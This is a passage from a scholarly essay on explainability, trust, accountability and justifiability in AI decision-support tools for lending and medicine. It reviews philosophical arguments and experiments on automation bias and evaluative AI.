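A language model can also put another model's score into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at identifying the most important features in a credit model on their own. A bank would do better to calculate the SHAP list first and use the language model only to turn it into sentences.

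The more dependable way to find a cause is to change the input and run the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code did. After the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters, only 1 of 30 did. A full investigation cost about $1–2, which is little compared with a disputed loan. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of which changes would matter.

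A language model can give different answers and different reasons for identical inputs, which is why Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also stresses this variability. A bank that uses a language model therefore has to save the original output, since a later run might approve an applicant whom the first run rejected. It also needs access to the old version of the model, which an outside supplier may have withdrawn.

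### Trusting now and answering later

Defining explainability as being able to answer for a decision seems to remove the conflict with trust, because people use the explanation after the decision has been made. The officer can accept the score of 58 without question in March, and an auditor can question everything about it in June, so neither person has to do both. Narayanan and Tan themselves accept that explanations can still be used to answer for a decision.

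But if the officer accepted the score without thinking, all they can truthfully say in June is "I followed the score because the bank told me to". Coeckelbergh would probably not accept this, because the officer didn't know enough when they acted and can't give the applicant a proper answer now. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that holding the right person responsible often depends on whether the user could understand why the tool made its recommendation. It also quotes the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who thinks explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose.

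The bank can reply that it answers as an organisation. Its analysts can reconstruct the score, its managers can say why they tell officers to follow it, and the officer only has to report what they did. Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor, so this can count as accountability. The applicant gets a true answer, but from people who took no part in the individual decision.

### What people do when they expect to answer

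A more serious problem is that people think ahead. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective but adds that many actors anticipate a negative judgement and adjust what they do. An officer who knows that an auditor may ask in June about the refusal has a reason to read the explanation in March. The officer would then be questioning the tool, as under the standard sense of explainability.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking, suggest that there is much to gain from this. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA report by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a study in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with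 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter followed it all six times.

The experimenters had told the students that the instruments were always right but the aid was not, and the students even underestimated the aid's reliability. Believing that a tool makes mistakes evidently isn't enough to make people check it.

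Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of these errors. A thesis by Wilkins cites the study among the evidence that accountability can improve performance with automation.

The results for professionals are less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly airline-type scenarios, and imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this correlation may arise because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Imposing accountability may have had little effect because professional pilots are already used to answering for their flying.

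Later studies are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable. León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, had 40 people manage resources with an AI agent. The half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more. This shows that expecting to justify a strategy can change how people work with an AI, but it does not show that they check the AI's advice.

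So expecting to answer for a decision later can make people scrutinise a tool when they use it, and a bank's audits may affect how much its officers trust the tool. But if this depends on people feeling accountable, a formal duty may not be enough. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that using AI can alter people's sense of their own agency and responsibility. An officer who feels that the score made the decision may not expect to be questioned about it.

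Whether the officer has reason to doubt the model depends largely on what the officer must answer for. An auditor who asks whether each refusal was right gives the officer a reason to doubt every score. But if the auditor asks only whether the officer entered the file correctly and acted on any warnings, the officer can do both and still trust the model.

People in the flight experiments also had something reliable to check against. A loan officer has no gauge that shows whether an applicant will repay, and may decide that following the score is the easiest choice to defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that people may reject a better decision in favour of one with a more legally defensible explanation. An officer who worries about a score but follows it anyway doesn't save any attention or catch any errors.

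### Blame for what users cannot control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest human operator can protect the system and its makers from blame. Our officer could easily end up in this position, with five minutes for each file, a model they cannot inspect and a manager who questions exceptions. Detailed records could make it worse by showing that an explanation was available on the screen and the officer never opened it. *Owning Decisions* notes that it is usually fair to hold people accountable only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it.

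In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry that explanations could shift blame from developers to algorithms or decision-subjects. People already blame algorithms for harm, and may blame them more if the algorithms appear to give reasons for what they do. They may also blame an applicant who is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, because the applicant can seem to have had control over the outcome even if they had no way of earning that much. Developers choose which explanations people see, so they could exploit this misplaced blame to hide their own part in the harm. Lima and colleagues support this mainly by argument, and don't measure how often it happens.

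One remedy is to hold the organisation responsible. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders can't tell who did what. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation responsible, or by holding the person at the top responsible for everyone below. Medical tribunals instead judge each doctor's own contribution. This is fairer to individuals, but the contribution is harder to establish when a tool helped to make the decision. If the regulator fines the bank, the bank may still discipline the officer, who would then have the same reason as before to check every score.

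If a regulator relieved clinicians like Zoe of liability for a tool's errors, as Narayanan and Tan suggest, the liability could pass to the developer. This might work like strict product liability in the US, where, according to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, people injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without proving how the manufacturer came to design it that way. Strict liability makes manufacturers, who have the expertise, responsible for testing, but it also makes their explanations irrelevant to whether they have to pay.

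Moving liability in this way protects the user's trust, but it removes one of the main reasons for wanting an account. Other reasons remain, since compensation doesn't tell a patient what happened or stop it from happening again. Under a fault-based rule, the account would stay central, but most of the questions would be about whether the hospital or bank had tested the tool properly and given its staff enough time. The officer or doctor would answer only for things they could control, such as entering the right data and responding to warnings.

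That seems fairer than asking them to defend every output, and it lets them trust the tool in routine cases. The experiments suggest they would also catch fewer of its errors, so the organisation would have to give somebody else the time and authority to look for them.

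## Explainability as having good reasons for a decision

A true explanation of a decision can show that the decision was unjustified. A loan officer who says "I refused because I didn't like the applicant's accent" has explained the refusal but hasn't justified it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, therefore propose replacing explainability with justifiability. On their view, an organisation that uses an opaque model needs an acceptable ethical justification for how this use distributes expected benefits and harms, but it doesn't need to know how the model works.

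One of their examples is a hospital model that predicts when patients will die. The hospital has to decide whether to tell patients the prediction, which could disrupt the rest of their lives. Explaining how the model made the prediction wouldn't help the hospital decide.

### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is what moved someone to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it.

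Babic and colleagues imagine John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a blood donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. He could have asked his doctor for a test but couldn't be bothered. His wish to find out explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, since a doctor's test would have told him just as much without putting anyone else at risk. Conversely, a healthy student who gives blood only to impress a friend has a good normative reason to do it, because hospitals need blood, but isn't moved by that reason.

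A model has no motives, so its "motivating" reasons are whatever produced the output. According to Babic and colleagues, post hoc explanations are supposed to give these reasons but don't. The weights that LIME reports, for example, change from one applicant to the next. The explanations don't give normative reasons either, because the methods take no account of what is morally relevant. Babic and Cohen had already argued against requiring such explanations by law in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*.

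### The appeal judge and the kidney queue

In US federal courts, a judge who hears an appeal usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact. She checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the reasons in his written opinion are sound. Even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police, she reviews his stated reasons, not his motives. Babic and colleagues think this is sensible, partly because several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same outcome, and partly because judges may not know why they decided as they did. They would review an algorithm's decisions in the same way. However, a trial judge writes his own opinion, whereas a model that ranks patients produces only a ranking, so someone else has to supply the reasons.

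Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 patients who are waiting for a kidney. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and otherwise in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients in the top 50 places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th and asks why. A SHAP list would not be a good answer. To justify his position, someone would have to compare him with the other patients on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed and how long he would benefit. They might also insist that race must never count, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, and they reach that view without examining the algorithm.

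They add, however, that the ranking might be justifiable if it came from a fair lottery. They doubt a lottery is normally the right way to allocate kidneys, but think it could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency. So whether a decision is justifiable can depend on how it was made as well as on the result.

In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may still be a good one if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if staff are missing signs of illness in Black patients. The hospital can't tell whether its rule is justified until it knows why the pattern arose. So here too it needs a partial explanation, though not necessarily one of the model's inner workings.

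### From justification to trust

Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Post hoc methods cannot reveal why an opaque model gave a particular output.
2. What an organisation owes the people affected is good reasons for its decisions, not a description of the mechanism behind them.
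3. People can find and assess such reasons without understanding the model.
4. Trust does not require understanding.

The fourth premise has good support. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that regulate medicines. Understanding can also reduce trust. If a simple, open algorithm for allocating organs cut people's chances of receiving one by a tenth for driving a red sports car, anyone who read its rules would trust it less.

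"Can be trusted" here means that the model deserves trust. Babic and colleagues don't say that users should stop questioning the model, although most people presumably take paracetamol without questioning it.

The first premise is less secure. In *Living with Uncertainty*, the philosopher Uwe Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She cites plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans and her accurate record. Human minds are opaque too, so she can't be certain that nothing else influenced her, but she has given strong reasons for the diagnosis. Peters argues that an opaque model with a good explanation tool could in principle offer the same kind of support. Developers can test whether the features the tool highlights matter by masking them, or by checking whether several methods agree. If he is right, one explanation could reveal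 something about the model and also help to justify its output. Even then, a list showing that debts lowered a score justifies a refusal only if debts ought to count, which SHAP can't establish.

The second premise is the most controversial. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, for example, defends a right to explanation. The premise is hardest to defend when an organisation has good reasons for a decision that it actually made on bad grounds.

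### Explaining decisions, not deciders

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, had already argued that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. A bank can use an opaque program to flag suspicious card payments, because the customer then confirms whether the payment was genuine. Refusing someone a loan calls for an explanation whether a person or a machine does it.

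Babic and colleagues present their proposal as a way of doing what Robbins suggests, but he asks for more than they do. He imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look balanced. The move might happen to be the best one, but nobody should take his advice on the next one. Robbins concludes that people need to know the considerations behind a decision as well as whether it was justified. Since opaque models can't supply these considerations, he would keep machine learning out of every decision that needs an explanation, including loans. Babic and colleagues would allow it for loans if the lender could justify the results.

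The "catch" in Robbins's title is an argument that explainable machine learning is pointless for such decisions. Suppose a model's explanation for refusing a loan is the applicant's height and neighbourhood. A person can reject this explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable. But if people already know that, Robbins says, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

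Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admissions test, and use machine learning to find the combination that best predicts talent. This answers the claim that machine learning is redundant, but it is a weaker defense of opaque models, because a program could learn the two weights and print them on a scoring sheet like Rudin's.

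Another problem with the catch is that recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones in advance. Nobody building a classifier for posts about religion would have thought to forbid the word "Posting", but anyone who saw LIME's output could tell that the word was irrelevant.

### Publishing a system's goals and results

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, ask organisations to publish what the public needs to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. They object that counterfactual explanations take the system's standards for granted. A loan applicant who is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough does not learn why the bank judges people by income. Such explanations can also mislead by suggesting discrimination when they show that a different race would have changed the decision, although the developers may have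 used information about race to make the predictions fairer.

Design publicity has four parts. Loi and colleagues illustrate most of them with a stadium considering face recognition at its gates to keep out terrorists.

| Part | What the public learns | At the stadium |
|---|---|---|
| **Value transparency** | The system's goals and the moral limits on it | Prevent attacks, treat people fairly and avoid too much disruption |
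| **Translation transparency** | How the developers turned those goals into something measurable | Admitting a terrorist counts as no worse than turning away a fan, and fairness means equal error rates across race and gender groups |
| **Performance transparency** | How well the system meets the goals, and how the developers tested it | Accuracy, error rates for each group, the test data, and conditions such as good lighting in which it works better |
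| **Consistency transparency** | Proof that the organisation applies the same rules to everyone | The gates use the same system for every visitor |

Critics can dispute each part. A security expert could object that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan, and a campaign group could object to how the database of terrorists' faces was compiled. Loi and colleagues want the organisation's justification to be open to criticism and revision, but don't expect it to persuade everyone.

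They also claim that when a system pursues justified goals to a justified degree and the organisation applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even the mistaken ones. They take this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions. Consistency matters because arbitrary exceptions show unequal respect. If a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but then gives it to the head physician's son regardless of the draw, it wrongs everyone else in the lottery.

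This creates a difficulty for decision-support tools, because the person who makes the final decision is there partly to make exceptions. An applicant with a letter confirming a promotion, for example, wants the officer to look beyond the score. Loi and colleagues warn that if everyone who wanted an exception got one, the system would no longer achieve its goals. A bank could address this concern by publishing a rule for exceptions, such as that officers will consider documented changes in income from any applicant. It would then apply the whole procedure consistently, including the officer's judgement. But it would also have to test that whole procedure, because the model's accuracy figures don't measure how well officers judge letters.

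### When people are justified in believing an output

Babic and colleagues require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable. Computational reliabilism is a theory of how people can be justified in believing a computer's output when nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Formanek developed it in *Grounds for trust* (2018) for scientific simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. The theory builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how their eyes work.

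Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines the condition for algorithms as follows:

*S* is justified in believing output *o* if and only if a reliable algorithm produced *o*.

A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Reliability depends on how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is only evidence of it.

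Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) adds debate among scientists. For example, the company BenevolentAI used its system to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The exchange gave doctors a better idea of when to act on the system's suggestion, without anyone examining the system's internal workings.

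Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that the theory has weak points. Researchers rarely have every relevant indicator of reliability, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. A system can also classify a patient with cancer as healthy and still be reliable overall, and the theory doesn't settle whether doctors may keep relying on the system after that.

Accuracy alone isn't enough for reliability in Durán's sense. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time, though the underlying figure, 0.954, measures how often the network would rank a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. He argues that the researchers still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their facial features. Developers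 can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and the result had no sound scientific basis.

Durán and Pozzi call the same network reliable because its predictions were accurate. They say people still can't trust it, since a judge who sentenced someone for the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights. Durán's objection concerns whether to believe the output, but the objection about sentencing would stand even if research one day confirmed a link between faces and crime.

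Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, distinguishes epistemic justification, which is about whether people have good grounds to believe an output, from normative justification, which is about whether they may use the system. The first may be necessary for the second but doesn't guarantee it. A hospital could have a kidney model that predicts survival very accurately and still allocate kidneys unfairly. Another hospital could have an admirable policy of giving kidneys to those who will benefit most, but a model that is bad at identifying them. Tom would have a legitimate complaint against either hospital.

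### Good reasons found for a bad decision

Suppose a bank's model gives women lower scores, and it refuses a loan to a woman with heavy debts. When she complains, the bank cites her debts. They may be a good reason to refuse her, but they are a pretext if the bank would have lent to a man in the same position.

Good stated reasons are not always enough, even in the appeal-judge analogy, which seems to protect the bank because the appeal judge reviews only those reasons. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, and an original judge who took a bribe might have written a flawless opinion. They treat bribery as an extreme exception. Such violations would be much less exceptional in lending, because discrimination also breaks a rule about how people may decide, and an opaque model can discriminate without anyone intending it. US credit law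 already bars the bank from citing her debts if they weren't among the factors that lowered her score.

Babic and colleagues could reply that an organisation must justify its decision-making process as well as individual outcomes. They also point out that a false justification at least commits the organisation to a claim that others can examine. If the bank says it refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, an auditor can look at everyone above that level. If the bank lent to 60 of 100 such men but only 5 of 100 otherwise similar women, debts can't be the real ground for the refusals.

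This audit is probably the best defence against pretexts, and it works even if nobody can interpret the model. But the auditor is asking what made the difference to the bank's decisions, which is a question about the model's "motivating" reasons. Justifiability therefore still needs some explanation, and faithful records to check that explanation against. Like other audits, this one will miss most isolated mistakes.

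### A justified system that makes a mistake

Even a well-designed model will refuse loans to some people who would have repaid them. Loi and colleagues say that this can be fair to those people, because better information may not exist, may cost too much or may invade people's privacy. Buijsman compares this to a criminal trial, where the procedure can be just even though it sometimes convicts an innocent person, as long as it reaches the right verdict often enough.

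Robbins gives an example that seems to show the opposite. A nurse asks why a heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, and someone answers that the surgeon must have been right because she is the best in the world. Her record doesn't answer the question, because she obviously made a mistake.

The examples are compatible if a procedure excuses only undiscovered errors. Before anyone noticed the sponge, the patient had good reason to rely on the surgeon. Once it was found, the surgeon's record was irrelevant to whether the sponge should stay in the patient. Courts follow the same principle when they hear an appeal based on new evidence. A bank can defend refusing an applicant whose file looked bad, but once it knows that the file lists a car loan twice, it can't defend the refusal by citing the model's overall accuracy. Even a justified system therefore needs a way for people to contest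 decisions and have individual errors corrected.

### Patients unlike those in the tests

Robbins mentions a program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless. It outperformed dermatologists overall but did badly on dark skin. A single accuracy figure can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Correct results | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
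| **Light skin** | 950 | 922 | 97% |
| **Dark skin** | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A doctor who relies on the 95% figure for a patient with dark skin makes a serious mistake, even though the figure is correct. Durán's definition handles this case correctly, because these patients fall outside the range of cases in which the program usually succeeds. A post hoc explanation might not reveal the problem because, as Robbins says, the program is worse at recognising cancer on darker skin but doesn't treat skin colour as a sign of cancer.

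Performance transparency is more useful here, since it lets the doctor see whom the developers tested the program on and how well the program worked for each group. Loi and colleagues give the example of hospital data from Brazil and Japan, where the causes behind the data may differ. But nobody can publish results for every kind of patient. Someone has to notice that this patient has a rare condition, or that the camera is new, and decide whether it matters.

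### What the decision-maker still has to judge

If an organisation has validated a tool and justified its use, the decision-maker can generally accept its outputs without asking how it produced them. They still have to judge whether the tool suits the case. A doctor might check that the patient resembles the patients it was tested on and that the scan is clear enough, and then accept the result. This is fairly similar to how a climber checks that a rope is right for the route and then stops thinking about it.

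The doctor's question is still partly about reliability, so it still conflicts with an unquestioning attitude. But asking it is a much narrower task than searching every explanation for hidden errors. The doctor can ask it before seeing the output, and software can do part of the checking by rejecting images or patients outside the tested range.

Computational reliabilism requires a little more openness than Nguyen's kind of trust. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that reliability provides "defeasible reasons" to use outputs in action and further deliberation, meaning reasons that other evidence can outweigh. For example, a doctor who knows that a blood sample got mixed up should disregard even an excellent model's result.

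An accurate output also does not settle what to do. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, points out that medical decisions depend on the patient's values as well as on predictions. A patient might reject the treatment most likely to succeed because it would end an activity that matters greatly to them. Even a doctor who fully trusts the prediction still has to work out with the patient what to do.

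Holm thinks such shared decisions also call for an explanation of the output. He discusses an opaque system that recommends removing both of a cancer patient's breasts. The doctor can tell her that the system is well validated, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others, and Holm doubts this is enough for her to make an informed choice. Design publicity would help somewhat, because she could learn whether "best" means the longest life, the lowest risk of recurrence or something else. The doctor could also look for medical evidence that supports the recommendation. If there isn't any, the only reason left is the system's track record, and she may reasonably want more than that before such an operation.

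The amount of scrutiny also depends on how often someone must justify a decision. A doctor who must find good reasons for each patient's place in the queue will notice if there seem to be none for Tom's, and will have grounds to doubt the ranking. This catches errors but requires almost as much deliberation as reading explanations. Babic and colleagues would require justifications for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, but not for every trade by a financial algorithm. For decisions in between, people could request a justification. In routine lending, an officer could therefore trust the scores until an applicant made such a request, and the bank's managers could defend the lending policy as a whole.

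The main practical danger is that trust in the output may weaken people's attention to the case. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. In another study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without an AI scored 55.5%. Those helped by an AI that was right 86% of the time scored 53.9%, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the AI disagreed. A hospital or bank that wants to justify using a tool therefore has to test how well its staff decide with it, including on cases that the tool doesn't suit.

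## Explanations as material for the user's own judgement

If people use explanations to contest, answer for or justify decisions, the decision-maker can usually trust the tool in routine cases. Another proposal gives up that trust and expects decision-makers to keep questioning the tool. On this view, a good explanation helps them form and test their own judgement instead of simply accepting the tool's output.

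### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes two imaginary friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. At one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, yet most decision-support tools work like Bluster.

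Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The tool may narrow the options, but it doesn't recommend one. The decision-maker picks an option, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then do the same for any other option. Miller intends this for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale, which probably include most loans.

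Miller's main argument is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer. Ordinary explanations make this worse because they support the recommended answer. A counterfactual explanation, for example, can show why the model rejected another option but not why that option might be right. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

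### One diagnosis with each kind of tool

In Miller's example, a patient has a mark on their back that could be any of seven conditions. A tool that makes recommendations might display "basal cell carcinoma", a type of skin cancer, and give the mark's position and colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as its reasons. The doctor checks these reasons and finds that they make sense, so she will probably accept the diagnosis.

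An evaluative tool lists all seven conditions and highlights the three it has not filtered out as unlikely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma and sees the same four points in its favour, along with three against it: the mark is asymmetric, it itches, and its colour has recently changed. Asymmetry and changing colour are well-known warning signs of melanoma, so she looks at the evidence for melanoma next.

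Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe a way to calculate how strong each piece of evidence is. The weight of evidence that a feature xᵢ gives to a hypothesis h is

woe(h | xᵢ) = log [P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h)]

The weight is positive if the feature is more common when h is true than when it is false. Here are some invented figures for basal cell carcinoma, using natural logarithms:

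| Feature | How common with this cancer | How common with the other conditions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bleeding** | 40% | 10% | +1.39 |
| **Asymmetric shape** | 20% | 50% | −0.92 |
| **Recent colour change** | 15% | 30% | −0.69 |
| **Total** | | | −0.22 |

A total of −0.22 lowers the odds of this cancer by a fifth. If the doctor suspects that the patient is wrong about the colour change, she can ignore that feature, because Le and colleagues let users judge how important each feature is. Her judgement then changes the total to +0.47, which raises the odds by 60%.

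The weights can be added like this only if the features are independent of each other once we know the diagnosis. If asymmetry and colour change tend to occur together, adding both weights will count some of the evidence twice, and the doctor has to allow for that too. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

The doctor in this example questions the diagnosis much more than the tool. Miller separates working out what is wrong with the patient from working out whether the tool's reasoning is sound, and Narayanan and Tan's deliberative attitude is mainly about the tool. A doctor could compare all three diagnoses carefully and still accept every weight without question. She could not tell that the weight for bleeding should have been 0.5, and she might never look at a condition that the tool had wrongly filtered out. Evaluative AI therefore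 removes the recommendation, which she might trust too much, but she may still trust the evidence too much.

### Critical engagement

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, would still have the model give a recommendation, but want doctors to treat it like a colleague's opinion. A doctor engages critically with a model if she assesses why it made a recommendation, considers how those reasons affect her own view, and decides whether to change her mind. To do this, she needs an explanation that is reasonably true to the model and she can understand without training in computing.

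In one of the paper's examples, a doctor favours treatment X but the model recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. She changes her mind and can use what she learned with future patients. In another example, a nurse has a feeling that a patient is going into cardiac arrest but can't say why. The model makes the same prediction, and its explanation cites a particular breathing pattern, which the nurse can look for in future.

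If the model were opaque, the doctor who favoured X would face a dilemma. If the model is more accurate than she is, keeping to her own view would probably be worse for the patient. But deferring to the model would mean acting against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, and Lim and colleagues think she could lose some of her integrity by doing so. An explanation helps if it settles the disagreement. If she understands the model's reasons and still finds them weak, she faces much the same choice as before.

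Some reasons are also hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues discuss a model that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, partly because he plays badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand in for an active life, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. That could be useful, but the doctor would be guessing how badminton relates to the recommendation. They themselves warn that a doctor who fills the gaps in an opaque recommendation may deceive herself and her patient.

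Another objection is that doctors could engage just as well with good reasons supplied by a language model, whether or not those reasons produced the recommendation. Lim and colleagues compare such a system to a doctor who hires a rhetorician to defend all her decisions. The rhetorician can make anything sound convincing, so the arguments give patients little reason to trust the doctor. Savulescu also co-wrote *Justifiability and AI*, which holds that organisations don't need to explain how a model works. The two positions are compatible because *Critical Engagement* treats transparency as a benefit to weigh against others, such as accuracy, rather than as a requirement.

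Speed is another of those benefits. Lim and colleagues cite a study of children in cardiac arrest outside hospital, in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to discharge by 12%. They accept that in emergencies the harm from taking time to engage critically may outweigh the benefit.

### Early experiments on overreliance

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that AI recommendations improved people's performance but that explanations did not improve it further (reported in Kornowicz, 2024, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*). Le and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Researchers had hoped that explanations would make people more critical of wrong outputs.

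In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation or making them wait for it. This reduced overreliance somewhat, but people's overall performance didn't improve significantly, and they liked these designs least. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested in 2023 that overreliance can be a strategic choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. They found that explanations could reduce overreliance, depending on the task and the type of explanation.

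### Tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, but didn't tell the participants this. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. A third, the evaluative group, saw evidence for and against all three price levels.

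| | Answer and evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the model when it was wrong** | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| **Disagreed with the model when it was right** | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| **Time for the whole task** | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth. The evaluative group scored best and took no longer than the other groups.

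But the design benefited from how often the model was wrong. Compared with the group that saw the model's answer, the evaluative group accepted about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and rejected about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If those rates stayed the same for a better model, evaluative AI would do more harm than good once the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. That threshold assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one, and it would be lower if some did not.

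Le and colleagues also found what they call deceptive evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high. They had compared the options as intended, and were misled because they believed the evidence.

Kornowicz got less encouraging results. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. The evaluative group could press buttons to see evidence for and against, generated with SHAP. The other groups saw a recommendation, the evidence, both or neither.

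Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The evaluative group had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, close to the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation, and 63% of them opened all the evidence every time. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 92% of the people without AI mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% of the evaluative group. Kornowicz suspects that people were letting the AI do some of their thinking, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

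Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller measured each person's threshold as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that the person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the person says yes on weaker evidence.

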